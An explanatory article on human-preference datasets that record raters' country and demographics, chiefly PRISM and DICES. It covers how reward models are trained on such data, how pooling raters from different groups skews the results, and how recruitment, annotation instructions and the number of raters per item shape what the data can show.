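# Preference datasets that record raters' nationality and demographics, and the reward models trained on them

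## What information about raters adds to a preference dataset

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements about chatbot responses. Usually, a person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these judgements to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most early datasets record nothing about the raters. Some newer ones include rater metadata, such as each person's country, language, age, gender, ethnicity or education. Researchers can use this metadata to study whether people in India and people in France want the same things from a chatbot, and to try to train a model that predicts each group's choices.

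The main datasets with rater metadata are PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment. PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield et al., *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) links ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, each of whom had live conversations with some of 21 language models, to a profile of each person. DICES (Aroyo, Taylor et al., *DICES Dataset*, 2023) contains judgements by raters in the United States and India on whether a chatbot's response is unsafe. Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli et al., *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

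### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early and influential round of data collection at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers hired crowdworkers to chat with a language model about any task that text can handle. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Each pick produced a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (here, the whole conversation so far), two responses, and a label for the one the rater preferred. In another version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. Workers also rated how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted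 the rest equally.

Some developers get several preference pairs from a single ranking. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained on every pair in each ranking, which gave them six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine.

A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a modified output, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

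P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would lead to the same prediction, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward.

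Training penalises the model more when it gave a lower probability to the rater's choice. The penalty for each pair is −ln(p), where p is that probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty. A vote for A pushes the gap between the two scores wider with a force of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and a vote for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. If many people vote on the same pair, these pushes cancel out exactly when the predicted probability of A equals the share of votes for A. Real datasets often have one vote per pair, so the model has to generalise from similar pairs, but training still pulls it towards the average choice.

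Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, which makes sense only if the scores match what people choose. Bai and colleagues checked this on pairs they had held out of training. Reward models trained only on the helpfulness pairs gave probabilities close to how often raters made each choice, and models trained on both kinds of pair were slightly under-confident. The researchers cautioned that this result depends on the crowdworkers representing the chatbot's users well.

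### What pooling does to two countries

Take one pair of responses and two countries. In the first country 80% of people prefer A, and in the second only 30% do. The first country supplies 90% of the data. A global reward model, meaning one that learns from everybody's choices with no information about the rater, receives a single stream of votes. The share for A in that stream is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75

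So the model learns a 75% preference for A. That is 5 points too low for the first country, which is tolerable. For the second country it is 45 points too high and picks the wrong winner, since most people there prefer B. A chatbot that maximises this reward will favour A in both countries.

Replacing the 90–10 split with equal amounts of data from each country would spread the error more evenly but not remove it. The pooled share would then be 55%, which is 25 points off in both countries. To remove the error, the model needs the country of each vote as an input, so that it can give different answers for different countries.

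*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

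The data don't include the size of that loss, because a preference pair records only which response a person chose. Suppose 80 of 100 customers each gain 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20 each lose 10. The total gain is 80 and the total loss is 200, yet the vote is 80 to 20 for leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, a pooled reward model orders responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. They point out that such a reward model is in effect an election, and that raters have a reason to misreport their preferences to sway it.

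*MiCRo* (2025) looks for hidden groups of raters without using metadata. It treats the population as a mixture of subgroups, each with its own reward function and Bradley–Terry formula, and with weights that depend on the prompt. The sum above is a mixture of this form, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But many different mixtures produce the same votes. A share of 75% for A could come from the two countries in the example, from a uniform population in which everyone picks A three times out of four, or from one in which three quarters of people always pick A and the rest never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of rater, and that researchers would need rankings of at least three responses.

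A country label is a more direct solution if country is the division that matters. It isn't in the Pell Grant case, where recording every rater's nationality but no one's income would not help.

### Keeping each judgement separate

Metadata about raters is of little use if the dataset's creators have already merged the judgements. Several people often judge the same item, and creators commonly publish only the majority's label. In the two-country example, they would publish "A" and omit even the 75% figure. Data that keeps each rater's judgement is called disaggregated.

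*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) sets out four levels of detail at which a dataset may report labels: one merged label per item, the distribution of labels, each anonymous rater's labels, or each rater's labels with information about that person. Only the last allows a comparison between countries.

The same researchers measured how well majority labels represent individual raters, using datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion in text. They compared each rater with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect. When the task was to spot disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was similarly low for about a third of the nearly 1,500 sentiment raters. In the sentiment data, White raters agreed with the majority label more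 than Black raters did, with an average kappa of 0.42 against 0.37, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant. The standard deviation within each racial group was 0.26 or 0.27, about five times the gap between the groups, so knowing a rater's group helps little in predicting their judgments.

Averages can also make the choice of raters seem unimportant when their individual judgements differ. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared separate pools of raters on the same items, using sources that included MultiPref, a dataset in which both crowdworkers and screened experts judged 10,461 pairs. Two pools disagreed substantially on individual items but still produced the same ranking of six language models. This match was partly luck, since the same disagreement would have changed a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86.

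### Instructing raters or asking for their own view

Raters' answers depend on whether they are asked to apply the dataset creators' guidelines on what a good response is or to give their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. To show how much the results can differ, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

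| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects for chance agreement. The detailed guidelines increased agreement, whereas people given only a short definition disagreed as much as people giving their personal view.

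If raters in two countries apply the same guidelines, their labels will look alike, and a researcher studying national preferences could easily mistake compliance with the guidelines for shared taste. Selecting raters for agreement has a similar effect. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), 100 crowdworkers judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and the researchers kept the 24 workers whose answers were close enough to their own. That is reasonable when the task is largely to check whether a quotation supports an answer, but in a dataset about differences of opinion it would remove the differences the dataset is meant to record.

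Asking raters for their personal views makes it hard to tell whether a disagreement between them is sincere or the result of a careless click, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. Kirk and colleagues accepted this drawback for PRISM and gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good.

### A dataset without rater profiles

Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset shows what is missing when judgements aren't linked to the people who made them. Zhang and colleagues list it with 169,352 comparisons, 115 raters, one rater per prompt and no disaggregation. The figure of 115 is probably too low, because it matches the number of general workers who answered a demographic survey, and Bai and colleagues report answers from another 28 people in a "select" group. The work was also unevenly spread. When Bai and colleagues picked out their most productive workers, roughly 20 people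 had produced about 80% of the data.

In the survey, 94 of the 115 general workers described themselves as white. But the answers were anonymous, so nobody can link them to particular choices or check whether, say, older raters preferred different responses. Even with rater profiles, HH would not be suitable for comparing countries, because most of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers whom the researchers recruited in the United States. HH also doesn't fit neatly into either approach to instruction, because the researchers largely left "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuition but also gave them written advice, such as never to reward a response for saying something false.

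DICES has the rater profiles that HH lacks, but it contains no preference pairs. Raters see a conversation and judge only the chatbot's last response. In a sample item that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, a user says they are fine, the chatbot replies that they need not talk to it, and raters answer yes, no or unsure when asked whether this is unsafe for any reason. The Bradley–Terry formula does not apply because it uses the difference between two responses' scores, and each conversation has only one rated response. A developer can instead train a classifier that estimates how likely a rater is to call a response unsafe, with separate estimates for Indian and American raters if the data can support them. The developer can use the classifier to filter responses or to add a penalty to a reward model's score. Unlike a reward model's score, the classifier's output can be interpreted on its own,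 since 0.5 means an even chance that a rater will call the response unsafe. However, a developer cannot use it to determine which of two safe responses people would prefer.

### Two questions

There are early signs that data about raters can show how preferences differ between countries. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by participants' ratings. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since they also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people are noisy.

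The other question is whether models trained on the data learn those differences. The early evidence is less encouraging. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) took a reward model trained on PRISM and fitted a line for each of 1,394 raters to convert the model's score into that rater's own score. These personal lines cut the prediction error by 8.6%. Raj then tested whether six traits explained the differences between raters: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and how high a rater's scores are in general, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Region had no detectable effect. The test concerns how people use a rating scale, not which response they prefer, and a region is coarser than a country. Still, a rater's nationality, even if recorded accurately, may be of little help in predicting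 their judgments.

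## Recruiting raters from many countries, as PRISM did

The PRISM project began with a review of 95 academic papers on human feedback. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) reports that the feedback in those papers usually came from small groups, who did not necessarily represent larger populations. PRISM was an attempt to collect feedback from a much wider range of people and to find out whether it matters whom developers ask.

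### Thirty-three recruitment studies

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. Participants had to be fluent in English. They also had to live in the country where they were born, because the researchers did not want expatriates to represent a country. Prolific's records of where people were born and lived were sometimes wrong or out of date. In PRISM's survey, 179 people (12%) gave different countries of birth and residence, and the researchers kept them in the dataset.

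About 100,000 Prolific workers met both conditions, but 69% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and every eligible worker in Africa was in South Africa. An open call would have recruited mostly Americans and Britons. The researchers therefore ran 33 studies: one for the US, one for the UK, 30 for other single countries and one that pooled Asian countries. They set quotas to give world regions similar numbers of participants, capped each country outside the UK and US at 100 places, and balanced men and women where the pool was large enough. Because of the quotas, Portugal supplied only 7 participants from 3,284 eligible workers, while New Zealand supplied 77 from 389.

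The UK and US studies instead used census-matched samples, which Prolific offers only for those two countries. The shares of each age group, gender and ethnicity in these samples follow a simplified version of the national census. Each sample needs at least 300 people, so the researchers opened 300 places in each country. The final counts were higher, at 386 for the US and 341 for the UK, because two cyberattacks interrupted people in the middle of the task. Their places timed out and went to others, and many of the original participants later came back to finish.

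### Breadth against depth

A researcher who can afford 1,500 participants could recruit 300 people in each of 5 countries, or 20 people in each of 75. The second plan would include people whom earlier datasets left out entirely, but the researcher would learn little about any one country. If half of a random sample of 20 people prefer a response, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 300 people, it is about 6 points, and the sample is large enough to compare groups within the country, such as older and younger people.

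PRISM combines two census-matched samples with 31 other studies, and the 300-person minimum for a census-matched sample largely determined the balance between them. The two census-matched samples supplied 727 of the 1,500 participants (48%), and the other studies averaged 25 people each. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the dataset towards two Western countries that are already over-represented in AI research, and they suggest that other researchers can remove or downsample those participants.

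A larger budget would not have made it possible to recruit 300 people in every country. In 14 of the 32 countries with a study of their own, Prolific had fewer than 300 eligible workers. Even a sample of 300 is small for studying combinations of traits. When Kirk and colleagues tried to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity together, the quota for Black women aged 18 to 24 came to 0.83 people.

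The 75 countries PRISM reports are participants' countries of birth, and many of them have a single participant. The participants lived in 38 countries.

### The survey

Participants first filled in a survey that asked how familiar they were with language models (61% said somewhat, 28% very and 10% not at all) and what they used them for. Then they wrote two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave (the researchers call this a constitution) and a short description of their own values. They also rated how important it was to them that a model be factual, safe, creative and so on, and finally gave their demographic details.

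Before seeing any responses, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important. Each had an average importance rating between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Participants were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had performed on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. Both sets of ratings correlated only weakly with the preferences they had stated in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. For example, people may find it hard to state preferences in the abstract, or may care about safety but never discuss anything dangerous. A developer therefore can't rely on a questionnaire to learn which responses people in a country will choose.

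### Six conversations with a hidden score

Participants then had six conversations with language models, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they chose a topic that was important to them, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they chose a topic that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Participants wrote every prompt themselves.

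The software sent the opening prompt to four models drawn at random from 21 and showed the responses without naming the models. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four responses. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it, because people who can see their scores may anchor on earlier ones.

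Participants then had to continue the conversation with the highest-scoring model for at least one more turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns. At each later turn, the model produced two responses to the same message, and the participant rated both. The two responses differed only because language models choose their words partly at random, and they were more alike than the four opening responses.

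| What PRISM contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 |
| Participants with conversations | 1,396 |
| Countries of birth | 75 |
| Countries of residence | 38 |
| Language models | 21 |
| Conversations | 8,011 |
| of which unguided | 3,113 |
| of which values-guided | 2,460 |
| of which controversy-guided | 2,438 |
| Turns | 27,172 |
| Rated responses | 68,371 |

A slider records more information than a choice between two responses does. Scores of 80, 60, 58 and 20 can be converted into a ranking, and so into six preference pairs, but the ranking omits the size of the gaps between scores. In this example, the rater scored the last response far below the others and the middle two almost equally.

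A drawback of sliders is that people use them differently. One person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80, and the scores alone don't show whether a harsh rater has a stricter scale or received worse responses. Many scores also sit at exactly 1, 50 or 100, the two ends of the slider and its starting position. Kirk and colleagues write that in hindsight it might have been smarter to ask for rankings, or for both rankings and scores. The scores also decided which model participants talked to next, so they can't rule out that some participants gave the top score to a model, for example an offensive one, because it would be more fun to talk to.

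### Who raises which topics

In the first of the paper's three case studies, the researchers tested whether different people start different conversations. They converted all 8,011 opening prompts into numerical representations of their meaning and used an algorithm to group similar ones. The algorithm placed about 70% of the prompts in 22 topics, including job searches, recipes, abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and left the rest unassigned. For each topic, the researchers estimated how a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the probability of raising it, holding the other traits and conversation type constant.

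This gave 638 coefficients for identity, of which 73, or 11%, were statistically significant at the 99% level. About six would be significant by chance, so identity affects what people talk about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and less about finding a job. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region.

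The effects are real but small. The regressions explained an average of 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a topic, and at most 11%, even with conversation type included. Some of the coefficients are hard to interpret. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to raise the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% gave their religion as Jewish, so the data can't separate the effect of region from the effects of nationality or religion. The timing also mattered, because the study began less than two months after the attack of 7 October 2023.

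### How rankings move between regions

In the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' scores for the opening responses. They converted the scores into pairwise contests and counted a gap of 5 points or less as a tie. Their ranking method, Pairwise Rank Centrality, works like a user who keeps switching models. At each step, the user considers another model at random and moves to it with probability equal to the share of contests it won against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the user would spend with it in the long run. With only two models, one of which won 75% of the contests, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25. If all 21 models were equally good, each would score about 0.05.

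Cohere's command model ranked first overall, but some models' ranks varied by region. Among participants from Africa, mistral-7b ranked 7th, compared with 14th overall. In the United States, palm-2 ranked 6th rather than 2nd, and in Asia, llama-2-7b ranked 14th rather than 7th.

These apparently large moves are based on small samples. In the researchers' random samples of 100 people, support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. This noise arises because, among 100 people, a given pair of models is compared only about 14 times. A win rate based on 14 comparisons has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily seem to differ. PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and the ranking used only some of them. The label "Africa" is also broader than the sample, since 91 of those 118 participants were born in South Africa.

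The type of conversation also changed the ranking. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and badly in unguided conversations, while claude-2 did the reverse. In the ranks that Kirk and colleagues plot, 13 of the 21 models moved five or more places in at least one region, but only two moved that far in any type of conversation. This difference doesn't show that region matters more, because noise alone would make the regional rankings vary more. Each model has more chances to move across seven regions than across three conversation types, and each region has only a fraction of the participants in the analysis, all of whom contributed to all three types.

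A real regional difference may still have little to do with culture. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for writing principles that would reproduce a set of choices. The researchers applied it to 30 choices by a group of PRISM participants who were unusually fond of mistral-7b, and the resulting principles strongly favoured concise responses. Thirty choices are too few to be sure, but a taste for brevity explains the group's preference for the model at least as plausibly as any difference in values.

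Style affected the scores in the whole dataset as well. In a regression on about 30,000 opening responses, Kirk and colleagues found that a refusal lowered the score by 9 points and each additional 100 characters raised it by nearly 3. The features they tested, including lists, line breaks and phrases such as "As an AI", together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

### When one group picks the model for everyone

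In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues examine how feedback from a narrow group affects other people. The ideal experiment would train a separate model on each group's ratings, but they considered that beyond the scope of their paper. They instead used a simpler setup in which a group chooses one of the 21 existing models for everyone. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes later training runs that compare PRISM's full pool with more representative panels.

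The PRISM researchers worked with the US sample and repeated the analysis for the UK. In some rounds they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole sample. In others they drew 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. For each group, they selected the model its members had rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited the whole sample and, separately, people who were not men, not white or under 45. They call this welfare and measured it by the model's average rating and by how often people had picked it when it was among the options shown.

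Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Restricting the group to one kind of person also tended to hurt everyone outside it. When only men chose, the results for the US sample as a whole were worse than when 100 people from the full sample chose. The mixed group was at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but left non-white people worse off. White people are a majority of the sample, so a model that pleases them will tend to raise average satisfaction. A developer who looked only at that average would therefore prefer the less representative group. The paper's summary of these results lists men and white people as groups whose choices hurt people outside the group, but it does not mention the over-45s.

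No single model would have satisfied most people. In the US sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when its response was among those they saw, compared with the 25% expected from a random pick among four. Since each participant saw only a few models at once, 45% is an upper limit on the share who would choose it over all 20 others.

Kirk and colleagues caution that samples of this size may be unrepresentative in ways nobody measured, such as income or politics, and that some of the differences between groups could be noise. They also note that the experiment cannot show whether men chose a different model because they have different tastes or because they had talked about different things.

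### Country or topic?

That last caveat applies to every comparison between groups in PRISM, including comparisons between countries. Participants chose their own prompts, so people in different countries rated responses to different questions. Suppose model M beats model N in 70% of contests about cooking and 40% of contests about politics, and that this is equally true in two countries. In the first country, 80% of conversations are about cooking. In the second, 80% are about politics. The win rates for M are

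first country: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64

second country: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46

The ranking would show that people in the first country prefer M and people in the second prefer N, although their tastes are identical.

A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so in principle it can learn that M answers cooking questions well without relying on the rater's country. But this only works for topics that people from both countries have asked about. If every prompt about a country's elections comes from that country, the reward model can't learn from the data how people elsewhere would have rated the responses.

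The researchers gave participants this freedom to encourage natural conversations and see what people would choose to discuss. They offer two main replies to the problem it creates. One is a balanced subset of the data, containing only participants who completed equal numbers of unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. This subset keeps 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations, and the rankings above are based on it. Balancing prevents a country from looking different merely because its participants had more controversial conversations, but participants in different countries may still have discussed different controversies.

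The other reply uses nearly identical prompts. Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of opening prompts that had almost the same meaning but were written by different people. The groups averaged 3.8 prompts each, or about 1,030 prompts in all (13% of the total). In 84% of the groups, the writers were at least as diverse as a random selection of participants. Fourteen people asked whether God exists, for example, and half of them were religious. So people of different backgrounds do raise some of the same questions. The exceptions are the subjects where a national difference would be most interesting. Gun laws came up mainly among white Americans, Scottish independence among white Britons, and treaties on indigenous rights among Australians and New Zealanders.

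The researchers then found 40 cases in which different participants had rated the same response to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. In 44 other cases, one participant had received identical responses from two or more models, and the average gap was only 5.8 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ even when the conversation is the same.

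The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the two numbers make it look. In 26 of the 40 cases only two people had rated the response, and many of the prompts were greetings. Eight people rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ran from 21 to 100, probably because they used the slider differently rather than because they disagreed so much about a greeting. The 5.8-point gap is also a generous measure of consistency, because those participants saw the identical responses side by side. They might have been much less consistent if they had rated the same response again a week later. The comparison mainly shows that individuals differ, and 40 cases, mostly with two raters each, are too few to show differences between countries.

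Recent work with the same conversations suggests that topic is the stronger of the two influences. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added a new question, such as what salary the user should ask for, to the end of conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, and had three language models answer it. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the two furthest groups were $342 apart on average. Recommendations for individual conversations differed by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the advice, and topics were partly a proxy for the user's demographic group. The experiment measured models' advice rather than people's preferences, but it shows how a model trained on such conversations could appear to respond to who someone is when it is mostly responding to what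 they asked about.

The confusion can also make a global reward model, or a chatbot trained on everyone's data, look better than expected. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that different users tend to ask different things, so a model given no information about the user can still learn which responses suit the people who usually ask a given kind of question. If such a model does nearly as well as one given the user's country, that may be because the prompt already provided much of the same information.

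### Models from 2023

Kirk and colleagues chose the 21 models in October 2023. The list includes gpt-4, claude-2, palm-2 and several versions of llama-2, which were among the best available then but are now three years old. Claude 3 and Llama 3 had outperformed some of them by the time the paper appeared in April 2024, so the rankings are of little use to anyone choosing a model today.

A more serious limit for training is that reward models learn from the contrasts raters saw, and many of PRISM's contrasts are between a usable response and one with a basic fault. Some of the 21 models had been trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation. The researchers told all of them to keep responses to about 50 words and capped their length, and participants complained that some responses stopped in mid-sentence. In 9% of conversations at least one model refused to answer, and 73%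 of the time the participant then chose a model that had not refused. A reward model can learn from data like this that people dislike refusals. But the choice that matters with current models is between two long, competent answers, and the data provides less evidence about which one a person in Chile or South Africa would prefer.

PRISM also could not record some preferences. Developers had already trained most of the models towards particular norms, and participants could only choose among the behaviours the models produced. If people in some country would have liked a style of response that no model in 2023 produced, their ratings do not show it.

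The survey, the participants' profiles and the prompts are less outdated, since none of them depends on the models. Two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues recruited 530 of the participants again, from 52 countries, and collected about 67,800 new judgements linked to the old profiles. The participants again wrote their own prompts, and this time they compared four versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024.

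## Deciding how many people rate each item, as DICES did

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same response. DICES instead chose the conversations for its raters and had at least 60 people judge each one. The number of different raters who judge an item is its replication, and most annotation tasks have only three to five, according to Aroyo and colleagues. Higher replication means that the same number of ratings covers fewer items. The smaller part of DICES contains 36,400 usable ratings of 350 conversations. That many ratings would have covered 7,280 conversations with five raters each, or 36,400 with one.

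### What a single rating cannot show

Suppose a researcher collects one rating for each of 1,000 conversations. People in country A rate 500 of them, chosen at random, and people in country B rate the rest. In both countries, half of the ratings are "unsafe".

Two very different situations would produce this result. In the first, nationality makes no difference, and every conversation splits both populations down the middle. In the second, people within each country always agree, but the two countries never do. Everyone in A finds half of the conversations unsafe, and everyone in B finds the other half unsafe. More raters per conversation would reveal which situation is real:

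| | One rating per conversation | Ten raters from each country per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals disagree, countries don't | About 250 of 500 "unsafe" in each country | About 5 of 10 "unsafe" in each country |
| Countries disagree, individuals within them don't | About 250 of 500 "unsafe" in each country | 10 of 10 in one country, 0 of 10 in the other |

One rater from each country would not be enough. If the two disagreed on half of the conversations, the cause could be individual differences, or the countries could be united on opposite sides of those conversations and in agreement on the rest. The researcher needs at least two people from the same country on the same conversation, in order to compare disagreement within a country with disagreement between countries. (Community Alignment gets some of this benefit more cheaply, by giving many raters some of the same prompts.)

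Single ratings can still show that people in one country call more responses unsafe overall, and they are often the best way to find out which of several systems is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating for each document than with two ratings for half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to compare pairs of models with human judgements. For a given budget, more items helped most when the metric counted wins, while more ratings per item helped most when it measured the average distance between a model's scores and people's. Even with 1,000 items, the comparison based on distance needed at least 25 raters.

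### How the researchers made DICES

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe response. Each has at most five turns. The researchers drew two samples:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
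| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Conversations per rater | A subset | All 350 |
| Traits controlled in recruitment | Country, gender | Ethnicity, age, gender |

Everyone in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, so a difference between groups can't come from the topics they chose, as it can in PRISM. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that the ratings in the larger DICES set, however, came from two phases four months apart, with 96 raters in each and 19 people in both.

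The single safety question in *SimBench* summarizes a longer form. Raters of DICES-350 answered eight questions about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation and two about policy violations, such as promoting a brand. A response counted as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of the 16, and as unsure for a rater who answered "unsure" at least once but never "yes". By this rule, just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

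The rule magnifies small errors. Someone who clicks "yes" by mistake on 1% of the questions would label about 15% of safe responses unsafe. The rule also hides some disagreements, since a rater who objects to racism and one who objects to a product endorsement both count as saying "unsafe".

Careless raters were therefore a serious concern. The median time per conversation was two minutes, or about 12 hours for all 350. The researchers looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe another warning sign, an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. Someone inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone. But disagreement is a questionable warning sign in a dataset about disagreement, because a rater with a rare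 but sincere view can look careless. The removals were also uneven across groups. The published counts imply that the researchers removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been more careless, but either way, every later comparison between groups depends on these decisions.

Filtering can't fix a misunderstanding that many raters share. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that DICES-350 raters sometimes judged the entire conversation when they should have judged only the chatbot's last response. Since the users were trying to cause trouble, a harmless reply to an offensive message could be labeled "unsafe". Adding raters who misread the task the same way would only make the wrong label look more certain.

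Safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. In 30% of all conversations, they chose "unsafe" while the majority chose "safe".

Raters filled in an optional demographic survey after finishing the task. Aroyo and colleagues reproduce the form, which asked about gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age group, education, native language and disability, but not nationality. The country listed for each rater is where the researchers recruited them. Many answers are missing from DICES-990, where the published age groups include only 117 of the 173 raters. This may be why *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 119 raters in that set.

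### One conversation, three training targets

In one DICES-350 conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 judged the reply unsafe, 35 judged it safe and 8 were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters (9 people) and 70% of the 23 Black raters (16 people) called it unsafe. They suggest that generations of racial violence explain Black raters' greater sensitivity.

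A developer who wants to train a classifier on this conversation can turn the votes into a target in three ways:

| Target | Value for this conversation |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Unsafe (probability 1) |
| Overall distribution | 0.59 unsafe, 0.34 safe, 0.08 unsure |
| Distribution per group | 0.36 unsafe for White raters, 0.70 for Black raters, 0.64 for everyone else |

If the classifier only has to predict the probability p that a rater says "unsafe", the usual training penalty is

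−t ln(p) − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

where t is the target. The penalty is lowest when p equals t. The majority label therefore pushes the classifier towards certainty, although 43 of the 104 people did not call the reply unsafe. The overall distribution pulls it towards 0.59. The third target requires the rater's group as an input, and the classifier can then output 0.36 for one group and 0.70 for another. A developer who blocks everything above 0.5 would block the reply under either of the first two targets. Under the third, the developer would have to decide whether one group's objection is enough to block it for everyone.

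The first two targets also depend on who happens to be in the pool. In a pool of 80% White and 20% Black raters with the same opinions, the share saying "unsafe" would be

0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.43

and "unsafe" would no longer have a majority. DICES-350 deliberately has similar numbers of raters from several ethnic groups, so its pooled figures don't estimate what the US population thinks.

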